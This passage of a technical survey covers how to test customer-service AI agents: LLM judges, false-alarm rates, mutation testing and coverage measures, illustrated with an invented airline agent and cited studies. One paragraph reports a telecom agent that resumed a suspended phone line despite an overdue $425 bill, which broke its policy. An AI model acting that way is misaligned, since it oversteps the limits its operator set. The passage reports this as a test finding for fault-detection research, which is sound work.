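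| Give the same kind of ticket to a customer with a different name | The refund rule stays the same | One customer has an exemption in the records |
| Leave out the message that identifies the booking | The agent asks which booking the customer means | The customer has logged in and has only one booking |
| Find the booking by surname instead of reference number, then agree to cancel | The same booking ends up cancelled | Two bookings have the same surname |

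The relation about names is worth testing. Zheng and colleagues cite a study of systems that search documents before answering, in which up to a third of the relations failed after small changes to demographic details.

The last relation in the table would catch the fault in the airline's designed cancellation flow, where the agent did not save the reference number after finding a booking by surname. In both runs, the customer would read "Your flight is cancelled." Comparing the replies would therefore find nothing wrong, but comparing the databases would show that one of the bookings was still active.

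## Judging whether a reply is wrong or irrelevant

Metamorphic relations can show that two answers conflict, but a tester also has to decide whether a single reply is acceptable. Suppose a customer asks the invented airline's agent to move a basic fare to Friday, which the rules forbid. Here is how seven oracles, ordered from strict to flexible, would check what the agent does:

| Oracle | What it checks | What it misses or gets wrong |
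|---|---|---|
| Exact text | The reply matches a listed sentence, such as "Nobody can change the date of a basic fare" | Correct replies in other words, which it reports as failures |
| Expected intent | The agent recognised a request to change the date | A wrong answer after correct recognition |
| Database state | QX41 still has its original date | A false promise that changes no record |
| Stated values | Any date, price or refund in the reply matches the records | False statements without a value, such as "Changes are no problem" |
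| Source document | The airline's rules support each claim | Errors in the rules themselves; true claims that don't answer the question |
| LLM judge | The reply meets written criteria, in a model's opinion | Mistakes the model doesn't recognise; facts it hasn't received |
| Human | The reply meets the same criteria, in a person's opinion | Facts the person doesn't look up; people also disagree and cost more |

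The strict checks take little compute and give repeatable results, so it makes sense to use them wherever they apply and leave the rest to a judge, as STELLAR does with its two fitness scores.

### Checking a reply claim by claim

A judge that reads a reply as a whole can miss one false statement among several true ones, as *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out. The usual remedy is to split the reply into claims and check each one against a source. *FActScore* (2023) scores a long text by the share of its claims that a chosen source supports.

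Averaging over claims is too lenient for testing an agent, because a reply with nine true claims about baggage and one false refund promise would score 90%. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists the assumptions behind the score: all claims matter equally, nobody could dispute whether the source supports them, and the source doesn't contradict itself. A refund promise matters more than a baggage tip, and company policies sometimes contradict themselves. A tester should therefore fail a reply for any false claim about money or bookings. The score also ignores omissions, so an agent can score well by saying very little.

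Splitting a reply into claims needs its own rules. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) requires each claim to make sense alone, without words like "that", and forbids adding background knowledge. If the whole reply is "Yes", the claim has to come from the question, which *TriQua* (2026) allows for replies too short to state a fact. *TriQua* also leaves out pure advice, but a customer-service tester should be careful with that exception, because "You should phone us to get your refund" implies that a refund is due.

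Each claim then gets a verdict. *PICon* (2026) uses three: the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it, or doesn't settle it. The third verdict is necessary because a claim can be true even if the document doesn't mention it. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds a fourth label for irrelevant claims.

### Checking whether a reply answers the request

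To judge relevance, the tester first lists the customer's requests, using earlier turns to work out what words like "it" refer to. A reply is relevant if it answers each request, asks for something the agent needs, or explains why the agent can't help. Luo and Gao similarly have a model split a conversation into separate requests before judging whether information is missing, which keeps greetings out of the assessment.

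Negi and colleagues used separate labels for in-car assistant failures that might otherwise all be called "unhelpful". An assistant can refuse without reason, answer a different kind of request, skip one of several requests, or miss a condition. If the driver says "never mind", dropping the subject does not count against the assistant.

Extra material in a reply is weaker evidence of a problem. *Skill-based Agentic Evaluation for Real-time Data Science Tasks* (2026) checks every claim in a reply against only the expected facts that are relevant to the question, so unrelated claims lower the score. In customer service, this method would penalise an agent for adding a useful departure time. It is safer to fail a reply only if it leaves a request unanswered or if the additions make the answer hard to find.

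We can apply both sets of criteria to two replies. Ruiz booked a basic fare 30 hours ago, and the agent has just said that Ruiz would get no refund for cancelling QX41. Ruiz asks, "Can I move it to Friday instead?"

| | "Basic fares are refundable for 24 hours after purchase." | "Yes, I can move QX41 to Friday for $50." |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Basic fares are refundable for 24 hours | The date of QX41 can change; the change costs $50 |
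| Source | The refund rule supports the claim | The date rule contradicts the first claim; no document mentions a $50 fee |
| Factual error? | No | Yes |
| Request | Move QX41 to Friday | Move QX41 to Friday |
| Irrelevant? | Yes, because Ruiz still doesn't know whether the date can change | No |

The first reply would have been reasonable one turn earlier, when Ruiz asked about a refund, so a judge told only to check whether the reply "fits the conversation" might pass it. The second reply looks helpful, and a judge can fail it only if the judge is given the date rule and told that QX41 is a basic fare.

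### How well judges agree with people

Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with human ones. Simple percentage agreement can mislead when most conversations pass. If two people each pass 90 of 100 conversations at random, they will agree on about 82 of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

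If the two people actually agree on 90 conversations, kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

F1 measures how well a judge identifies one category, such as failed conversations. Precision is the share of the judge's reported failures that are real, and recall is the share of real failures that the judge reports. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high.

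Negi and colleagues had twelve people and six models score 37 generated conversations from 0 to 2 on four qualities. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which treats a near miss as less serious than a large disagreement. It averaged 0.65 between pairs of people, and 0.68 between a person and either GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini. The other four models scored between 0.57 and 0.60. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini seem to agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, but with only 37 conversations, the 0.03 difference doesn't establish that they judge better than people.

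For pass-or-fail verdicts, GPT-5-mini's F1 was 0.94, the same as the human average. If most of the 37 conversations failed, a judge could score nearly as high by failing every conversation. At the main experiment's 82.7% failure rate, that judge's F1 for identifying failures would be about 0.91. The raters scored whole conversations, so the study doesn't show how accurately the judge labelled single turns as irrelevant.

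The judge chosen for STELLAR, GPT-4o-mini, did worse. Sorokin and colleagues had ten people at BMW each rate the same 30 replies, and the judge reached an F1 of 0.71 against the majority, so some of STELLAR's reported failures were probably false alarms. The raters agreed with each other fairly well on relevance (0.62 on a version of kappa for several raters) but less on whether a reply was too wordy (0.43).

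Judges can do much better when the criteria are specific. *Benchmarking Contextual Understanding for In-Car Conversational Systems* (Habicht, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models as judges on 600 restaurant recommendations. Of these, 100 matched the driver's request, and 500 contained one planted error in the location, opening hours, cuisine, price or rating. The judge received the restaurant's details and explicit rules, such as a maximum drive of 15 minutes. DeepSeek-R1 reached an F1 of 0.99, equivalent to two wrong verdicts in 600. A panel of three small models passed 61 of the 500 bad recommendations and rejected 16 of the 100 good ones.

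Price errors were the hardest to judge, because some judges reasoned that "top-tier" need not mean expensive. One judge also missed that a ramen restaurant had already closed at 20:00 when the driver asked at 20:40. Real replies may be harder to judge, since they can contain several errors, or errors of kinds not listed.

Giebisch, Friedl and colleagues (2025) separately tested how well language models judge relevance and factual consistency in *Automated Factual Benchmarking for In-Car Conversational Systems using Large Language Models*. BMW experts wrote questions about a car manual and labelled 103 answers from the company's assistant. GPT-4 with a plain prompt agreed with the experts on 90.2% of the relevance labels and 92.2% of the consistency labels. When several copies of GPT-3.5 discussed each answer, they agreed with the experts on 93.2% of the relevance labels but only 21.3% of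 the consistency labels. A tester who compared the two set-ups only on relevance would have chosen the one that was far worse at judging consistency.

These percentages also need a comparison with chance. Llama 3 8B agreed with the experts on only 14.5% of relevance labels in the same set-up, so reversing all its verdicts would have produced 85.5% agreement. Most answers were probably relevant, and this judge probably called nearly all of them irrelevant. If so, a judge that called every answer relevant would come close to GPT-4's score.

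### Why a low false-alarm rate can still mean many false alarms

Developers confirmed only some of the faults that AgentEval reported, according to *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*. The judge and the auditor (the model with access to the agent's code) had agreed that 69 functional test runs and 81 boundary test runs contained real faults. The developers checked these runs and confirmed faults in 43 of the functional runs (62%) and 43 of the boundary runs (53%).

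The average false-alarm rates for the individual agents were only 1% to 7%. These are percentages of the runs in which the agent behaved correctly, whereas the confirmed shares are percentages of the runs that the models flagged as faulty. When faults are rare, false alarms on even a small percentage of the correct runs can outnumber the real faults.

Suppose a judge detects 80% of faulty runs and wrongly fails 4% of correct ones. Here is what it would report in 1,000 runs:

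| Runs with a real fault | Faults detected | False alarms | Reported failures that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (20%) | 160 | 32 | 83% |
| 50 (5%) | 40 | 38 | 51% |
| 10 (1%) | 8 | about 40 | 17% |

The judge is equally accurate in all three rows. As developers repair an agent, a growing share of the remaining reports will be false, so testers should expect to spend more time checking reports for each real fault they find.

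AgentEval's boundary tests were close to the middle row. The auditor accepted about 945 test runs as valid, and 43 of them, just under 5%, were confirmed faults. The paper's averages imply that the judge also reported failures in about 35 runs that the auditor recognised as false alarms. Without the auditor, a developer would have had to read about 116 reported failures to find the 43 confirmed ones.

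The false-alarm rates are probably too low, because they rely on the auditor's labels. The 38 boundary runs that the developers could not confirm count as real faults in these rates. If all 38 were false alarms, the overall rate for boundary tests would rise from about 4% to about 9%.

Judges also pass replies they should fail. AgentEval's developers took 89 conversations that had correctly passed and edited one reply in each to contain a wrong value or a boundary violation. On average, the judge caught 74.3 of them and missed about one in six. Someone who reads only the reported failures will not find these mistakes.

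### When the judge cannot tell

Some runs don't provide enough evidence for a verdict. In AgentEval's experiments, 5% to 19% of functional test runs were inconclusive, depending on the agent, and so were 5% to 12% of boundary test runs.

Testers should report inconclusive runs separately. If 80 of 100 tests pass, 5 fail and 15 are inconclusive, the true pass rate could be between 80% and 95%. Leaving out the 15 would give 94%, which could overstate the performance of an agent that stalls on difficult requests.

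The right response depends on the cause. If the simulated user never asked the question, the tester should repeat the run. If the judge couldn't tell whether a refund was due, it needs the booking record. If the agent used up its turns without answering a clear question, the test should fail, as long as the turn limit was reasonable.

### Errors that the agent and judge share

A judge may accept an error for the same reason the agent made it. In Giebisch and colleagues' study, a driver asked how to turn on a car's "standby state", and the assistant gave the manual's instructions but called the state the "idle state". These are different states in this car, but the judges accepted the answer, perhaps because the words often mean the same thing elsewhere. An airline also has terms that are close in meaning but distinct, such as "credit" and "refund". A short glossary in the judge's instructions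 could prevent some of these mistakes.

The judge can also miss an error because it checks the answer against the wrong evidence. In the same study, the judges and the experts compared answers with the paragraphs that the assistant had retrieved. If the assistant retrieved the wrong paragraph and repeated it faithfully, the answer could still count as consistent. A tester should therefore select the source document independently of the agent.

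Using a different model as the judge helps only partly. AgentEval's agent, judge and auditor ran on models from three different developers, yet the judge and auditor agreed on 64 faults that people could not confirm. Discussion among judges can also spread a mistake. In Habicht and colleagues' study, GPT-4 Turbo rejected a suitable restaurant because its price category was "high" and the driver had asked for "premium elite". Its argument then led two other models to reject the restaurant too.

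### Judges for business agents

In September 2026, Luo and Gao described how Meta maintains judges for agents that serve many businesses. A reply such as "we ship to that address in three days" may be true for one shop and false for another, so the judges need each shop's facts. They also distinguish between an agent that overlooked information and a business that never supplied it. Meta can fix the agent's oversight but has to ask the business about missing information.

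Each judge answers one yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent followed the shop's procedure. All the judges use the same version of the shop's facts, and a program combines their answers into an overall result. If the result is wrong, developers can see which judge caused it.

Luo and Gao measure a judge's accuracy by its net detection rate, the share of faulty conversations it flags minus the share of good ones it flags. A perfect judge scores 1 and a random one scores 0. Their judges had been in use for over a year before the first audit against independently reviewed labels. In that audit, the rate for faults in the agent's own abilities was −0.022, slightly worse than guessing, although the measures for individual components had looked acceptable. By the final audit it had risen to 0.550, compared with 0.611 for human reviewers. For missing business information, the judges reached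 0.686 and the reviewers 0.553.

People and judges were more accurate together than either was alone. In the combined process, a person labelled each conversation without seeing the judge's verdict, and a more experienced reviewer settled disagreements. For one agent, this process identified completed tasks with 82.1% accuracy, compared with 75.6% for the judge alone and 67.9% for people alone. For a second agent, it improved on the better of the two methods by a similar amount. However, the figures have no margins of error, and the guidelines, judges and reviewers all changed during the audits, so it isn't clear which change helped most.

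### Correcting the reported failure rate

A tester who knows how often a judge errs can correct the overall failure rate, even without knowing which verdicts are wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula first developed for medical screening. In terms of failures, it is:

$$\text{true failure rate} = \frac{\text{reported failure rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

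Suppose people have labelled 200 of the airline agent's conversations and found a fault in 60. The judge marks 48 of those 60 as faulty, along with 7 of the other 140, so its detection rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 5%. It then marks 12.5% of 1,000 new conversations as faulty. The corrected failure rate is (12.5 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 10%.

Allowing for chance in both sets of conversations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%. About two-thirds of the uncertainty comes from having only 140 correct conversations to estimate the false-alarm rate. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first, then using the remaining effort to label whichever type of conversation would narrow the range most.

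The correction can make the estimate worse if the judge's error rates have changed. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had one model judge two other models' answers to biology questions. The judge's net detection rate was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Using the same error rates to correct both can reverse which model appears better. An airline that switches its agent to a new model therefore needs fresh labels before comparing the two versions.

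### How to calibrate a judge

1. **Collect conversations.** Take a random sample from tests and, if possible, customer logs, including conversations that the judge passed. If faults are rare, add some known failures. Edited conversations can fill gaps, but keep their results separate because planted errors may be easier to spot.
2. **Label them.** Two people who know the policy mark factual errors and irrelevant answers separately, without seeing the judge's verdict. They need access to the records and may choose "inconclusive". If they disagree about what a criterion means, rewrite it and label the affected conversations again.
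3. **Divide the set.** Use one half to improve the judge's instructions and keep the other half for the final check. Testing the judge on the examples that shaped its instructions would make it look too accurate.
4. **Measure both kinds of mistake.** Run the judge on the second half several times. Calculate the detection rate and the false-alarm rate for factual errors, then do the same for irrelevance. Read the wrong verdicts, since a missing record or an unclear term may explain many of them.
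5. **Decide when a person should check.** A person should confirm each reported failure before a developer changes the agent. People should also read a random sample of passes, with a larger share from tests involving refunds or cancellations.
6. **Repeat the check after changes.** New labels are necessary when the agent's model, the policy, the judge or the mix of customers changes. Occasional checks are useful even without an obvious change. After months of improvement, Luo and Gao's judge lost 0.07 of its net detection rate for missing business information within ten weeks.

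## Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Coverage is easy to measure, but testers mainly want to know whether their tests would catch a fault. Suppose one suite for the invented airline has 20 tests and covers half of the agent's rules, while another has 200 and covers nearly all of them. The larger suite will probably find more faults, but perhaps only because it has ten times as many tests. To find out whether coverage itself matters, researchers have to compare suites of the same size.

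### The evidence from ordinary software

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, made this comparison for five large Java programs. They drew 1,000 random suites of each size (3 tests, 10, 30, 100 and so on) from each program's own tests, 31,000 suites in total. They measured how much of the code each suite ran. They also used software to make thousands of slightly altered copies of each program, for instance by negating a condition or removing a call, and counted how many each suite detected.

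They compared the two measurements using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if suites with higher coverage always detect more faults and 0 if coverage is no guide. A tau of 0.94 means that, of two suites picked at random, the one with higher coverage detects more faults in 97% of cases. A tau of 0.46 means that it does so in 73% of cases.

When the researchers ignored suite size, tau was between 0.79 and 0.95 for all five programs. Among suites of equal size, tau was always lower, but by very different amounts. For Apache POI, a library for handling Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, so coverage was still informative. For Joda Time, a library for dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero, so higher coverage indicated only that a suite had more tests.

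The result also depends on how we count detection. Suppose the altered lines are spread evenly over a program. Suite A runs 50% of the code and detects 80% of the alterations there, while suite B runs 60% and detects 70%. B detects 42% of all the alterations and A detects 40%, but A tests the code it runs more thoroughly. Among suites of equal size, coverage had a moderate correlation with the share of all alterations detected and generally a low correlation with the share detected in the code the suite ran.

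Stricter kinds of coverage didn't help. The researchers also measured the share of branches each suite ran and the share of combinations of conditions within them. All three measures ranked the suites in nearly the same order, so testers may do just as well with the simplest one.

The study's design leaves out the faults that coverage should be most useful for finding. Inozemtseva and Holmes excluded any alteration that a program's full test suite could not detect, assuming it had no effect. This rule excludes every alteration in code that no test runs. Their suites also rarely reached very high coverage, and some earlier studies had found a relation between coverage and fault detection only at high levels. Dialogue suites can reach those levels more easily, because an agent may have only a dozen intents to cover.

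*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), presented at the same conference, drew a different conclusion. It argued that developers seldom compare several suites for one program and usually want to know how good their only suite is. Across roughly 200 suites written by developers for different open-source programs, coverage predicted how many alterations a suite detected, and the share of statements run was the best predictor. Adding suite size to the model did not improve it. Inozemtseva and Holmes replied that this result is hard to interpret, because coverage was already in the model and may have accounted for the effect of size.

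The dispute also reached Reddit and Hacker News. In *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage for Measuring Test Suite* (2015), a researcher who studies such alterations expressed concern about the discussion and described Inozemtseva and Holmes as recommending that everyone replace coverage with the share of alterations detected. Their paper suggests only that this share "may be a good substitute".

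### Planting faults in an agent

Testers can apply the same idea to a conversational agent by planting a fault in it and checking whether any test fails. The planted defect is a seeded fault, the altered agent is a mutant, and a suite that detects the fault "kills" the mutant. The suite's mutation score is

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{mutants that work and behave differently from the original}}$$

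The denominator of the mutation score excludes mutants that do not run and equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original. For example, removing a greeting from one flow may change nothing if other flows still include it. People usually have to identify equivalent mutants by hand.

Here are three possible mutants of the invented airline's agent:

| Seeded fault | Conversation that exposes it | Test that reaches the fault but passes |
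|---|---|---|
| The prompt no longer requires consent before a cancellation | Ruiz asks what cancelling would bring, and the agent cancels the flight | The customer agrees before the agent acts |
| The lookup tool reports every ticket as 20 hours old | A customer with a 30-hour-old basic fare asks about a refund | The ticket is 10 hours old, so a refund is due anyway |
| The cancellation flow leads to the step for changing dates | A customer agrees to cancel, and the agent asks for a new date | The test checks only that the agent recognised a request to cancel |

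A test kills a mutant only if it reaches the altered part, the alteration changes the agent's behaviour in that conversation, and the oracle detects the change. Coverage measures only whether a test reached the part. The right-hand column shows how a suite can cover every fault in the table without detecting any.

MutaBot automatically creates mutants of designed agents. It originally worked only with Dialogflow, where Botium's tests killed at most 37% of its mutants. *Towards Multi-Platform Mutation Testing of Task-based Chatbots* extended it to Rasa in 2025 with eleven kinds of alteration. Some remove an element, such as an intent or an entity, and others change the flow of a conversation by removing a step or changing how long a session lasts.

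The researchers used it on three Rasa agents: a rock-paper-scissors game, a food-ordering agent and a customer-service agent. They ran Botium's tests on each mutant and excluded broken and equivalent mutants from the results. The tests killed 49 of the 72 mutants with a missing element (68%), but only 21 of the 60 with an altered flow (35%).

Some mutants survived because no test reached the faulty part of the conversation. One mutant of the food-ordering agent no longer asked for an address when a customer chose home delivery. Botium never generated a conversation in which the customer chose home delivery, so it missed the fault. A tester who counted intents could still have marked ordering as covered.

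Other mutants survived even though a test exposed the fault. In the game, the researchers removed the entity that stores the player's choice, so the agent replied "You chose None" when the player said "Paper". The test still passed because Botium checked the intent and not the reply. More coverage would not have helped because the test needed a better oracle.

### The same intent coverage with different results

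Rapisarda and colleagues made a more direct comparison in their study of CTG, the generator that writes tests while talking to the agent. They measured the intent coverage of CTG, Botium and Charm on seven Dialogflow agents, then used MutaBot to create 97 mutants that were not equivalent to the original agents. The faults in these mutants included removed intents, renamed entities and changed priorities between competing intents.

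In the table, each cell gives the results for Botium, Charm and CTG in that order.

| Agent | Tests | Intent coverage | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 196 / 20 / 196 | 91% / 36% / 91% | 10 / 11 / 10 of 22 |
| Hotel booking | 233 / 21 / 233 | 83% / 50% / 83% | 9 / 7 / 11 of 16 |
| Weather | 11 / 11 / 16 | 50% for all | 5 / 7 / 6 of 13 |
| Currency converter | 39 / 17 / 39 | 66% for all | 3 / 3 / 3 of 6 |
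| Temperature converter | 15 / 15 / 19 | 60% for all | 6 / 6 / 8 of 16 |
| Appointments | 21 / 12 / 24 | 66% for all | 5 / 4 / 7 of 12 |
| News | 10 / 10 / 19 | 66% for all | 8 / 6 / 10 of 12 |

The three tools had equal intent coverage on the last five agents, but Botium killed 27 of 59 mutants, Charm 26 and CTG 34. Intent coverage therefore can't explain CTG's lead.

The number of tests explains at most part of CTG's lead. CTG generated more tests than either competitor for four of these five agents. For the currency converter, Botium and CTG each generated 39 tests and Charm generated 17, but all three killed the same number of mutants. Many of the extra tests only reworded a request, such as "Convert 10 Pounds to Dollars" and "How much is 10 Pounds in Dollars?"

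On the online shop, Charm covered 36% of the intents with 20 tests and killed 11 mutants. The other tools covered 91% with nearly ten times as many tests and killed 10. A difference of one mutant is too small to prove that Charm was better, but if intent coverage were a good guide to fault detection, Charm should have killed far fewer mutants than the other tools.

Counting entity values is a stricter measure, but it doesn't reliably predict how many mutants a tool kills either. On the news agent, CTG covered 56% of the values and killed 10 mutants. Botium and Charm both covered 11%, with ten tests each, but Botium killed 8 mutants and Charm killed 6. On the appointment agent, Charm covered twice as many values as Botium but killed one fewer mutant.

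Rapisarda and colleagues attribute CTG's success partly to its more systematic use of entity values and partly to its recorded replies, which help its tests detect when a mutant's reply differs. Neither intent nor entity coverage measures the quality of the expected replies.

These agents are small, and each has at most 22 mutants, so the experiment can't show how strongly intent coverage and fault detection are related in general. It does provide several counterexamples to the idea that two suites with the same intent coverage are equally good.

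### Faults in an agent's policy and tools

An agent built on a language model has fewer design elements for a program to remove, so researchers usually plant faults in its policy or tools. The developers of AgentEval did this for the four customer-service agents in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*. For a policy fault, they changed one rule in the agent's prompt. For a tool fault, they made a tool return or write wrong data. They ran the relevant tests five times on each mutant, with these average results:

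| Agent | Policy faults detected | Tool faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 6.4 of 8 | 4.8 of 8 |
| Retail | 7.8 of 8 | 3.4 of 8 |
| Telecom | 7.8 of 8 | 5.6 of 8 |
| Banking | 6.0 of 8 | 3.2 of 5 |

In total, the tests detected 28 of 32 policy faults (88%) and 17 of 29 tool faults (59%). These rates are higher than a tester should expect for arbitrary faults, because the developers chose faults that were relevant to existing tests and would be visible in the conversation. They excluded, for example, a tool that changes a refund amount while the agent's reply stays the same.

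The results are useful for judging coverage because every seeded fault involved a rule or tool that a test already used, so each one would count as covered. The tests still missed about one in eight policy faults and two in five tool faults.

Some of the missed tool faults did no harm. The retail agent often worked out the correct value from the rest of the conversation and ignored the tool's wrong one, so the judge rightly passed its reply. At other times, the agent noticed that the tool's result was wrong and transferred the customer to a person, as its policy required, and the judge returned "inconclusive". A developer would want to know about the tool fault in both cases, but a tester who sees only the chat may have no sign of it when the agent uses the correct value.

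The counts may also include some mutants detected by chance. A mutant counted as killed whenever the judge marked a relevant test as failed, even if the judge was wrong or the agent had failed for an unrelated reason. Running the same tests the same number of times on the unaltered agent would show how often this happens.

### Better tests or just more of them

Lin and colleagues used a stricter rule when they compared AdaT² with AgentEval. They counted a fault as detected only if a test passed on the original agent and failed on the mutant, and the auditor attributed the failure to the seeded fault. They created eight mutants of the airline agent and eight of the retail agent, each by rewriting one passage of the policy to require different behaviour. For the invented airline, a mutant's policy might make basic fares refundable at any time.

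They also tested a simpler generator that had only the exploratory conversations.

| Agent | Generator | Tests | Boundaries covered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | AdaT² | 300 | 75 | 8 of 8 |
| Airline | AgentEval | 90 | 71 | 5 of 8 |
| Airline | Simpler generator | 126 | 67 | 6 of 8 |
| Retail | AdaT² | 276 | 71 | 4 of 8 |
| Retail | AgentEval | 83 | 70 | 2 of 8 |
| Retail | Simpler generator | 83 | 60 | 1 of 8 |

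The number of boundaries a suite covered was a poor guide to how many faults it detected. AdaT² and AgentEval covered almost the same number for each agent, but AdaT² detected more faults. AdaT² also covered nearly as many boundaries for the retail agent as for the airline agent, but detected half as many faults. With only eight faults per agent, the choice of faults could explain some of this. All three suites missed the same four retail faults, including changes to the accepted reasons for cancelling an order and to the rule for transferring a customer to a person.

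AdaT²'s lead could simply come from having more tests, since AgentEval's suites had fewer than a third as many. The results for the airline agent support this explanation. AgentEval missed three faults, and it had 0, 3 and 1 tests of the affected rules, compared with 7, 13 and 13 for AdaT². Both suites detected the other five faults, for which the published counts imply that each suite had 56 relevant test runs.

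If we kept a random 90 of AdaT²'s 300 tests, we would expect about two, four and four of them to test those three rules. AgentEval had fewer still, but most of the gap would disappear. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that AgentEval is likely to detect fewer faults because its suites are smaller, with at most one test for each node and arrow in its graph.

Ordinary coverage would have revealed only one of AgentEval's three misses, the rule with no tests. The other two rules each had at least one test, so they would have counted as covered. It is therefore useful to report how many different tests each important rule has, and whether they include cases on both sides of the rule's boundary.

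AdaT²'s ability to write more tests can still be useful to a tester with enough machine time to run 300 of them. But the experiment doesn't establish that AdaT²'s tests are individually better. It also used only one suite per method for each agent, so it doesn't measure how much the results would vary between attempts.

### Whether seeded faults resemble real ones

A mutation score is useful only if the tests that kill mutants also catch real faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes cite several studies that support using automatically generated mutants as a substitute for real faults in ordinary programs. They also cite evidence that faults planted by hand are harder to detect than either. These findings may not apply to conversational agents.

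Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020) later proposed probabilistic coupling, a method for examining the question for individual faults. It assesses how well a set of test goals, such as lines to run or mutants to kill, represents a given fault. It then approximates the chance that a suite meeting all the goals would detect the fault. To use it for dialogue tests, researchers would need a collection of real agent faults to compare with the mutants.

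MutaBot's developers describe its mutants as realistic mistakes by an agent's designer, such as swapping two parameter names in a reply or failing to pass a value from one intent to the next. Such mistakes are plausible in a designed agent, but an agent built on a language model can fail differently, by breaking a rule that its prompt states correctly. In AgentEval's tests, the telecom agent resumed a suspended phone line without checking the customer's bills. A $425 bill was overdue, and the agent's policy allowed it to resume the line only after the customer had paid all overdue bills.

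A mutant whose prompt contains a wrong rule will probably follow that rule in most conversations, but an agent with the right rule may break it only occasionally. If it breaks the rule in one conversation in ten, a single run of a suitable test has a 10% chance of catching the fault, and ten runs have a 65% chance. A suite that runs each test once could therefore get a perfect mutation score and still miss most of these occasional faults.

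The results for the original agents also give us a reason not to rank the tools by seeded faults alone. On the airline agent, AdaT²'s tests detected all eight seeded faults but led to only one run with a real fault that a human expert confirmed. AgentEval's tests detected five seeded faults and led to three such runs, with fewer than a third as many tests. Across all four agents, AdaT² had 12 confirmed runs from 1,176 tests, and AgentEval had 6 from 350. These numbers are small, and several runs may have the same underlying fault, so they don't prove that AgentEval is better at finding real faults.

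### Counting neurons inside the model

Some researchers have tried to measure coverage inside the language model instead of the agent around it. A neural network consists of many small units, called neurons, that each produce a number in response to an input. Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage in 2017 by analogy with the coverage of program code. The simplest version counts a neuron as covered if at least one test makes its output reach a chosen threshold:

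$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U}\varphi(u), \qquad \varphi(u) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \max_{x \in D} h_u(x) \ge t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$U$ is the set of neurons, $D$ is the set of test inputs, $h_u(x)$ is the output of neuron $u$ for input $x$, and $t$ is the threshold. Suppose a network has four neurons and the threshold is 0.5. One message produces the outputs 0.9, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, and another produces 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Each of the first three neurons exceeds the threshold for at least one message, so coverage is 75%. Later versions of this measure divide each neuron's output range into intervals, check for unusually high or low outputs, or measure how neurons vary together.

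Researchers have doubted since at least 2019 that coverage measures indicate how well a network has been tested, but most of that work concerned image recognition. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) examined seven such measures on language models such as BERT, T5 and Llama 2. None of the models was a conversational agent. They had at most 7 billion parameters and did tasks such as classifying news and translating text.

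To test whether the measures respond to errors, Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly. They then changed characters or words to make two more sets of 5,000, one with changes that made the model answer wrongly and one with harmless noise. For example, changing "How" to "Htow" in a question left the model's answer correct, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made it wrong.

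Ren and colleagues report that adding inputs with wrong answers raised coverage by only 0.32% more than adding noise. Another passage in their paper gives 0.28%, and the increases in its table imply about 0.23 percentage points, but all three differences are tiny. The models' neurons responded mainly to the inputs being new, so a tester who saw neuron coverage rise could hardly tell whether the new tests had found errors.

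The measures were much better at recognising variety. Ren and colleagues compared the original 5,000 inputs with sets made mostly of slight variations on a few texts. One repetitive set was larger than the original, so a measure that only reflected the number of inputs would have ranked it first. In 26 of 33 combinations of model and measure, coverage was correctly highest for the original set and lowest for the small repetitive set. In 30 of the 33, coverage also reflected whether the inputs came from one category or two.

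Neuron coverage can also guide the search for new tests. Ren and colleagues generated 10,000 altered inputs at random, and 1,589 of them caused errors. When they instead kept altering the inputs that increased coverage under any of three measures, 2,045 of 10,000 caused errors. The difference is 4.56 percentage points, which matches the abstract. The figure in the paper's introduction, 3.35%, doesn't match the results table.

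The guided search found 29% more errors than random changes did, which could be worthwhile. But it needed all three measures, because the simplest version of neuron coverage found only 15 more errors than random changes. The guided search also took about 265 seconds of extra computation for classification and more than two hours extra for text generation. The comparison used equal numbers of inputs instead of equal time, so random changes might have caught up with the same time.

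Most companies could not use these measures on their own agents. For example, an airline that sends its customers' messages to a model run by another company normally has no access to the model's neurons.

### What coverage is good for

Low coverage is a useful warning because tests cannot detect faults in parts of a system they never reach. This holds even if high coverage is only weak evidence that a suite detects faults well. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using coverage to find parts of a program that need more tests. They object to setting a fixed percentage as a target, because a suite can reach it and still be poor at detecting faults.

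The same distinction applies to dialogue tests. The three generators in Rapisarda and colleagues' study often missed fallback intents, and they also tended to miss mutants in which an ordinary intent had become a fallback. The list of uncovered intents would have shown a tester where to write more conversations before anyone planted a fault. A list of delivery options would have done the same for the missing address step in the food-ordering agent.

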